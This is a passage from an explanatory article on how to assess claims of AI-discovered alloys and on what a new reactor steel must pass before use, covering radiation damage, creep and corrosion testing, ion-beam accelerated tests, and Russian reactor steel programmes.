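Most of the 3.4 million mixtures on the Texas grid would count as new by the loosest standard. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material should explain how it differs from known ones. For a reactor steel, that would mean publishing its composition next to that of the nearest existing grade.

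Identifying a material correctly takes more than one kind of measurement. The A-Lab relied on X-ray patterns, and Leeman and colleagues called for careful measurements of composition as well. The Texas team measured each ingot's composition at 15 points and found that elements were, on average, within about 0.4 percentage points of their targets. The Purdue researchers gave their model the measured composition instead of the intended one.

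How good a new material looks depends on which known material it is compared with. Rao and colleagues' best alloys expanded far less than earlier high-entropy alloys, which expand by around 10 millionths per degree, but slightly more than the Invar the team cast itself. The team hoped the new alloys would be stronger or resist corrosion better, but that is a separate claim. *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization* (2025) gives a clearer comparison. Its titanium alloy is 8.1% less dense than Ti-185, an aerospace alloy, and has a yield strength of 940 megapascals against 832, which makes it about 23% stronger for the same weight.

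The value of the AI's choices is the hardest of the five to establish. Researchers quoted by North Carolina State University recommend comparing an automated laboratory with a baseline such as random sampling, but few alloy teams can make enough samples to do this. Rao and colleagues reported that their method was more than 50 times as efficient as trial and error, because 7 of their 17 alloys (41%) had low expansion, compared with a historical rate of 0.8%. But the historical rate comes from work published between the 1930s and the 1950s, and those researchers did not have the 699 measurements that Rao and colleagues started with.

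Mulukutla and colleagues calculated their comparison too. Their strongest alloys lay in a small region with about 100 of the 27,000 candidates, and they put the probability of this under random sampling at 6.5 in a million. That figure is less decisive than it looks, because they defined the region after seeing the results. A search also needs to find a good region only once. The chance that 48 random picks would include at least one of those 100 alloys is

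1 − (1 − 100/27,074)⁴⁸ = 0.16, or 16%.

The model probably did better than chance, but not by as much as the smaller number suggests.

Choosing the first batch at random is an easy partial solution, because it shows roughly what luck alone would find. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes a search for materials that turn heat into electricity, which began with 22 random compositions out of 16,206 before a model chose the rest. In *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the reported advantage over a reference method varies more than a hundredfold between studies, but tends to peak at 10–20 experiments per variable. For a steel with five adjustable elements, that is 50–100 samples. Rosatom's line could make a random set of that size in one or two weeks at its forecast rate of ten samples a day.

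Results from these laboratories are rarely reproduced. Purdue's program selected both of its best alloys a second time, and the new samples again stayed below the target, but this repeat took place in the same laboratory. *Machine Learning Guided CALPHAD Design of Ru-Stabilized BCC B2 Refractory Alloys* (2026) describes a search run entirely on a computer. Two of the alloys it selected turned out to match ones that other groups had already made, which is a different kind of outside check.

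Outsiders can check a laboratory's results only if they have the details. Leeman and colleagues could challenge the A-Lab's results without making any samples because its team had published the X-ray patterns. To check an alloy, another laboratory would need at least its composition and heat treatment, and Rosatom has published neither for the material from its AI search.

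## What must a test sample pass before it can be used in a reactor?

A material must go through qualification, which consists of testing and regulatory approval, before engineers may use it in a reactor. A test sample is at the start of this process, even if a second laboratory has reproduced it. Qualification takes years because a reactor damages metal slowly and in several ways at once.

### How neutrons damage metal

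Uranium atoms release fast neutrons when they split. A neutron that hits an iron atom in the steel can knock it out of its place in the crystal, and that atom then knocks out others. Most displaced atoms drop into an empty place almost at once. The rest stay wedged between other atoms, leaving gaps elsewhere in the crystal.

Engineers measure this damage in dpa, the average number of displacements per atom. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *New approach to qualifying nuclear reactor components rolling out* (2026), core materials in some advanced reactors need to survive 200 dpa or more. In their 2020 talk, Dub and Rudskoy gave the conditions for new Russian reactor materials as above 650°C and 140 dpa. A reactor vessel is further from the fuel and typically receives less than 1 dpa in its lifetime.

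Over time the gaps gather into cavities and the metal swells. Neutrons also turn a few of the steel's atoms into other elements and release helium, which forms bubbles and worsens the swelling. Steel that swells by 6% in volume grows about 2% in each direction, so a one-metre fuel tube gets about 2 centimetres longer. Uneven swelling also bends the tubes and narrows the coolant channels between them.

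The same defects make steel harder, because they stop layers of atoms from sliding past one another. A metal that can't deform is more likely to crack. For steels that turn brittle in the cold, Margolin, Sorokin and Belyaeva (2024), in *A Link between Neutron and Ion Irradiation Hardening*, give a simple rule:

ΔT = k × Δσ

Δσ is the increase in yield strength caused by radiation, and ΔT is the rise in the temperature below which the steel is brittle. The coefficient k depends on the type of test and the steel's phosphorus content. If k were 0.5°C per megapascal, a steel whose yield strength rose by 200 megapascals would become brittle at a temperature 100°C higher than before.

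Hot metal under load creeps even without radiation, but radiation speeds it up.

### Lead and supercritical water

A corrosion test in lead has to control the oxygen as well as the temperature and flow. Hot lead readily dissolves nickel, and steel in it usually relies on a thin oxide film for protection. The film survives only if the lead contains enough oxygen, but too much can lead to solid lead oxide blocking the circuit. In July 2026 EnergyLand, a Russian energy news site, described tests of one way to supply the oxygen. Grains of lead oxide slowly dissolve in a side section of the circuit, and the flowing lead carries the oxygen round.

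Some parts of BREST-OD-300 must resist water as well as lead. *Research of corrosion behaviour of steam generator tubes for lead-cooled power unit* (Shutko, Marchenkov and Arkhipov, 2019) explains that the reactor's steam generator tubes have lead on the outside and water and steam on the inside, at 340–530°C and 17 megapascals. For these tubes, searching for one alloy to suit both BREST and VVER-SKD would make some sense, although the steam is below the critical pressure, unlike the coolant in VVER-SKD.

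The water in VVER-SKD would be under much higher pressure than in existing VVERs. In *Запас сверхпрочности* (2026), an August interview with the Russian magazine Expert, Dub put the pressure at more than 27.5 megapascals, about 270 atmospheres, and said the materials must last 60 years. Existing VVERs run at up to 16 megapascals and 324°C, while water would leave a supercritical reactor at up to 550°C, according to *Investigation of Stress Corrosion Cracking Resistance of Irradiated 12Cr Ferritic-Martensitic Stainless Steel* (2023), by Margolin, Pirogova and colleagues. They cite a test in which a common 9% chromium steel grew an oxide layer more than 75 micrometres thick after 1,500 hours at 600°C. That would be a serious loss for fuel cladding, whose wall is only around half a millimetre thick.

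Their own experiment, on which Dub also worked, tested for stress corrosion cracking, in which a metal cracks in a coolant under tension it would survive in air. The steel, which contained 12% chromium, was a candidate for parts inside the vessel. The team irradiated bars of it to about 12 dpa in BOR-60, a fast research reactor at Dimitrovgrad, some at 390°C and some at 550°C. They cut the bars into discs 10 millimetres wide, loaded each disc with a spring and kept it in water at 450°C and 25 megapascals for more than 500 hours. Oxide hid any cracks, so they then bent the discs further to open the cracks. They attributed only cracks wider than 8 micrometres to corrosion.

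| | Irradiated at 390°C | Irradiated at 550°C |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hardness | More than 50% harder | Almost none |
| Yield strength at 450°C (MPa) | 870 | 440 |
| Highest stress tested (MPa) | 561 | 304 |
| Result | Cracked at 424 MPa and above, but not at 296 MPa | No corrosion cracking |

The discs irradiated at 390°C were the only ones that cracked from corrosion, but they were also twice as strong, so a program that sorted materials by strength would have ranked them above the others. Before irradiation, this steel hardly cracks in hot pressurised water, so tests on a fresh sample would not have revealed the problem.

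### From a laboratory melt to an approved material

A laboratory usually begins by melting several versions of the alloy, in batches large enough to make standard test bars. Technicians pull the bars apart at different temperatures and break notched ones with a pendulum to measure toughness. This takes weeks or months. Atomenergoprom's samples could have been at this stage, or at an earlier one if they were too small to make a standard bar.

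Creep tests take far longer. A weight or machine pulls on a bar in a furnace, and instruments record how far it stretches over thousands of hours. Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use, expanding nuclear operating temperature* (2020) describes this testing for Alloy 617, a mixture of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose code sets design rules for power stations, lets engineers extrapolate creep data to three times the length of the tests. To get the alloy approved for 100,000 hours (11.4 years), the researchers needed data for 33,000 hours (3.75 years).

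Under the same rule, a part that ran continuously for 60 years would need

60 / 3 = 20 years

of creep tests. A designer can avoid this by planning to replace the part, but not if the part is a reactor vessel. Vessels generally run cool enough for creep to matter less, which is one reason that the temperatures planned for new reactors are such a problem.

Nuclear Engineering International reported that the All-Russian Thermal Engineering Institute (VTI) had run creep tests on pipes of EP302M-Sh, a steel for new reactors. Tests of single samples lasted more than 25,000 hours, and the total for all samples was about 400,000 hours. The pipes were 18 millimetres across with 3-millimetre walls, so the engineers had to design special samples and grips.

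Corrosion tests are easier to shorten, but shorter tests give less certain results. For a planned molten-salt reactor, Dub and Rudskoy reported materials that corroded at less than 30 micrometres a year after 100 hours in salt at 650°C. At 30 micrometres a year, a sample would lose about a third of a micrometre during the test. The annual figure is accurate only if the rate stays the same for a full year, about 88 times as long as the test. Corrosion can slow as a film forms, or speed up if the film breaks.

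The laboratory also irradiates samples in a research reactor. Samples in BOR-60 take about five years to reach 100 dpa, according to Margolin, Sorokin and Belyaeva. Irradiation makes the samples radioactive, so technicians have to cut and test them by remote control behind thick shielding.

Welding melts the metal and undoes its heat treatment, so a reactor's many welds need their own tests, including under radiation. For the licensing of the SVBR-100, another planned Russian reactor, *Some New RD Focus in Structure Materials Licensing* (Dedul, 2019) shows how the strength of EP302 steel and its welded joints changes with temperature and radiation dose.

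A steelworks then has to make the alloy on an industrial scale, where it cools more slowly and contains more impurities than a small sample. Dub told Expert that one nuclear component can need hundreds of tonnes of steel, with sulphur and phosphorus limited to thousandths of a percent. Batches also differ slightly, so the American team tested several batches of Alloy 617.

Finally, the material has to enter a design code and satisfy the regulator, which in Russia is Rostekhnadzor. ASME's volunteer committees meet four times a year and have to reach a consensus, which for Alloy 617 took three years and ended in autumn 2019. The whole Alloy 617 project took 12 years and cost the US Department of Energy $15 million. Counting earlier work and other funders, Idaho National Laboratory puts the total at decades and tens of millions of dollars.

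Alloy 617 was in some ways an easy case. It was already on sale, so nobody had to invent it or learn to make it by the tonne, and it was intended mainly for heat exchangers, away from the worst radiation. But ASME had not added a high-temperature material to its nuclear code since the 1990s, and Richard Wright, who managed the project, said reviving the process was a big challenge. A second alloy might get through the committees faster.

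### Two Russian steels

The vessel steel for VVER-SKD is the more advanced of two recent Russian examples. TsNIITMASH and the Prometey institute in St Petersburg improved an existing vessel steel, 15Kh2NMFA, partly by keeping its grains small throughout a thick piece. Dub told Expert in August 2026 that all the necessary laboratory and pilot-scale tests were complete. The steel's yield strength exceeds 650 megapascals at 400°C, and the institutes have developed welding materials that make equally strong joints.

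Even so, the steel was ready only for trial sections of a vessel. Dub said the remaining work was to develop methods for making full-size blanks and predicting the vessel's life, followed by industrial production and certification. Rosatom expects VVER-SKD to become a standard product after 2040. This steel was a modification of a known grade, so an entirely new composition would presumably take longer.

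It is less certain what stage the BR-1200 steel has reached. In February 2026, www1.ru (2026) reported that TsNIITMASH had developed the steel, which is austenitic, meaning it has the crystal structure of ordinary stainless steel. Austenitic steels usually keep their strength well in heat but often depend on nickel, so corrosion in lead is an obvious thing to check. Sergei Logashov, who directs materials science at the institute, told World Nuclear News that the steel combines the necessary resistance to corrosion and radiation with stability at up to 600°C. He also credited "the use of computer modeling" but didn't mention AI.

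Rosatom has not published how long the tests lasted or the radiation dose. Logashov's claim that the steel has better long-term strength than EP302 could rest on a few thousand hours of data or on tens of thousands. The institute also tested laser welding on austenitic and ferritic-martensitic steels, but it is unclear whether the new steel was among them.

Rosatom plans to start the first BR-1200 in 2036 and the second in 2038. If manufacturing and assembling the primary circuit takes five years, the steel would need approval by about 2031, five years after its announcement. That would leave time for one 33,000-hour creep test and little more than a year for everything else. The tests may have begun well before 2026, though, since companies often announce a steel late in its development. Rosatom could also build the first unit with an older steel.

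### How ion beams speed up testing

According to www1.ru, the Prometey method that Dub mentioned in November 2024 cuts an eight-year test to three months. It is for testing the properties of irradiated materials, "primarily corrosion cracking and strength". Dub said other properties needed similar methods.

He did not describe the method, but it is very probably the one Margolin, Sorokin and colleagues published in a Russian nuclear journal in 2025. Dub is one of the authors, most of the others are from Prometey, and the method covers both properties he named. The method uses ions instead of neutrons. Ions are electrically charged atoms that a machine can accelerate into the metal, where they displace atoms much as neutrons do, but far faster.

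| | Research reactor (BOR-60) | Ion accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 100 dpa | About 5 years | A few hours |
| Depth of damaged metal | Tens of millimetres | 2–3 micrometres |
| Helium and hydrogen | Form inside the metal | Need separate beams |
| Sample becomes radioactive | Yes | No |
| Mechanical tests | Standard bars | Tiny dents in the surface |

The comparison is from Margolin, Sorokin and Belyaeva, who also explain how to match an ion test to a reactor. A technician polishes a small steel disc and fires iron ions at it, or nickel ions if the steel is austenitic. Iron ions suit an iron alloy because they barely change its composition. The technician then compares the Vickers hardness of the damaged layer with that of undamaged metal. The increase in hardness gives the increase in yield strength, which the formula above converts into a change in the brittle temperature.

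Five years is about 44,000 hours, so a four-hour test does the damage about 11,000 times faster. Gaps and displaced atoms then have less time to meet and cancel out before new ones form, and the steel can end up harder than it would in a reactor. The researchers compensate by heating the sample more, which helps the defects move. They measure how much extra heat produces the same hardness as neutron damage, and call the result a transferability function.

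The 2025 method tests irradiated metal for cracking in hot water that imitates the coolant of a VVER or VVER-SKD. It also includes ways to measure swelling from a single sample and creep from samples under load during irradiation.

This probably explains Dub's two figures. Reaching a high dose in BOR-60 takes five years or more, and work on the radioactive samples could easily bring the total to eight. Ion irradiation takes hours, but a 500-hour cracking test takes three weeks, and preparing and examining the samples adds more time.

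American researchers have a similar method, called QUICC. Gary Was, who led its development at the University of Michigan, says it predicts a material's behaviour 1,000 times faster than a test reactor and for a thousandth of the cost. His team uses a second beam to add helium and has a chamber for irradiating samples in hot, pressurised water. In February 2026, the standards organisation ASTM was still considering the method, according to University of Michigan Engineering.

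### What an ion test can miss

The damaged layer is thinner than many of the grains in a steel, so researchers can't cut a normal test bar from it or use it to see how a crack runs through a thick piece. They therefore calculate the strength and toughness of the whole part from a dent pressed into the layer.

The dose also varies within the layer. In an example by Margolin, Sorokin and Belyaeva, the measured zone receives 12% of the peak dose near the surface and 80% at its deepest edge, and they set the target dose at about 61% of the peak. To imitate 100 dpa, the peak has to be about 163 dpa, and the dose in the measured zone ranges from about 20 to 130 dpa. This variation matters little for hardness, which stops rising at 10–30 dpa in these steels, but much more for swelling, which can start late and then keep growing. A 2019 slide by Dub and Risovany shows a steel with uneven porosity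 after ion irradiation to a maximum of 185 dpa at 650°C.

Some damage also depends on time. A brittle phase that takes 10,000 hours to form at 600°C won't appear after a few hours in an accelerator. An ion beam can't speed up how lead dissolves steel or how a loaded bar stretches at high temperature.

Creep has its own shortcut, which is to test at a higher temperature. Engineers often use the Larson–Miller formula, in which two tests at the same stress are equivalent if they have the same value of

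P = T × (20 + log t)

where T is the temperature in kelvins, t is the time to failure in hours and the logarithm is to base 10. A life of 100,000 hours at 600°C (873 K) gives P = 21,825. At 650°C (923 K), the same P corresponds to about 4,400 hours, or six months. The weakness is that the extra 50 degrees may dissolve the particles that strengthen the steel, or form others that would never appear in service.

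For an alloy that AI has chosen, the most serious limitation of the ion method is that it needs neutron data for calibration. In *Simulation of Stainless Ferritic-Martensitic and Austenitic Steel Hardening After Irradiation*, the same three researchers matched ion and neutron results for two chromium steels at 10–30 dpa and 350–600°C. One of the steels, EP-823, is well known for its use in lead-cooled reactors. A new composition has no neutron results, so a laboratory has to assume that it responds like an older steel of the same type. This is reasonable for a slight variation on EP-823, but less so the further a composition is from known steels. The laboratory also has to extrapolate from 30 dpa to the 140 dpa that Dub and Rudskoy mentioned, which is fairly safe for hardness. An American comparison, *Comparison of hardening and microstructures of ferritic/martensitic steels irradiated with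 fast neutrons*, goes up to 72 dpa.

Was, who is more optimistic, says that ions reproduced the critical changes in tests on two very different alloys. But results from only two alloys don't guarantee that ions will do the same in others.

### Screening or replacement

Dub did not say whether Rostekhnadzor would accept the three-month test in place of the eight-year one. The scheme that he and Rudskoy set out in 2020 still required reactor tests after ion tests. Computers would select the candidates, ion tests would compare them, and a full programme approved by Rostekhnadzor, including reactor tests, would follow for the final choice.

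They reported that they had used this approach to select the main material for the internal parts of VVER-SKD in only two years. Candidates had to pass a swelling test and then tests for problems such as corrosion cracking in supercritical water, with ion doses of up to 200 dpa. The chosen material was already in reactor tests by the time of the talk, so it is unclear what the later AI search, which also covered VVER-SKD, was meant to find. The aim may have been to find a replacement or a material for a different part.

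Screening is useful even if the reactor test is still required. Suppose a laboratory has 20 candidates, 4 of which would pass the reactor test. A candidate picked at random has a 20% chance of passing. If an ion test first rejects 12 of the 16 bad candidates and none of the good ones, 8 remain, 4 of them good, and the chance rises to 50%. The reactor test still takes years, but the laboratory is less likely to spend them on a material that fails.

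Reactor tests can get faster too. Dub and Rudskoy wrote that joint work with the Kurchatov Institute had shown how to increase the dose to samples more than tenfold in accelerated reactor tests. This avoids the thin-layer problem. MBIR, a fast research reactor of about 150 megawatts under construction at Dimitrovgrad, should also shorten testing, according to Atommedia's *IRC MBIR Advisory Board Committee on Materials and Fuel Research*. Builders were still installing its equipment in 2026.

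### Which shortcut saves more time

An invented timeline shows how much time each improvement saves. Suppose a new reactor steel normally takes three years to find, eight to test and four to approve.

| | Search | Testing | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 3 years | 8 years | 4 years | 15 years |
| AI search | 1 month | 8 years | 4 years | 12.1 years |
| Faster testing | 3 years | 3 months | 4 years | 7.3 years |
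| Both | 1 month | 3 months | 4 years | 4.3 years |

Faster testing saves 7.75 years, compared with 2.9 for AI search. Abakumov said in December 2026 that much research on the AI-selected material still lay ahead, which suggests that Rosatom is closer to the second row than to the last.

The last row is also too optimistic, because Dub's three months apply mainly to cracking and strength after irradiation. If the steel also needs 33,000 hours of creep tests, testing will take at least 3.75 years, bringing the total to about 7.8 years. Approval might also take longer, since the regulator would have to examine the new test method as well as the new steel.

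Faster testing is also much harder to justify than a faster search. If the AI picks a bad composition, the tests should reject it, and Rosatom loses some time and money. But a shortened test could pass a bad steel, and the fault may not appear until the steel has spent years in a working reactor.
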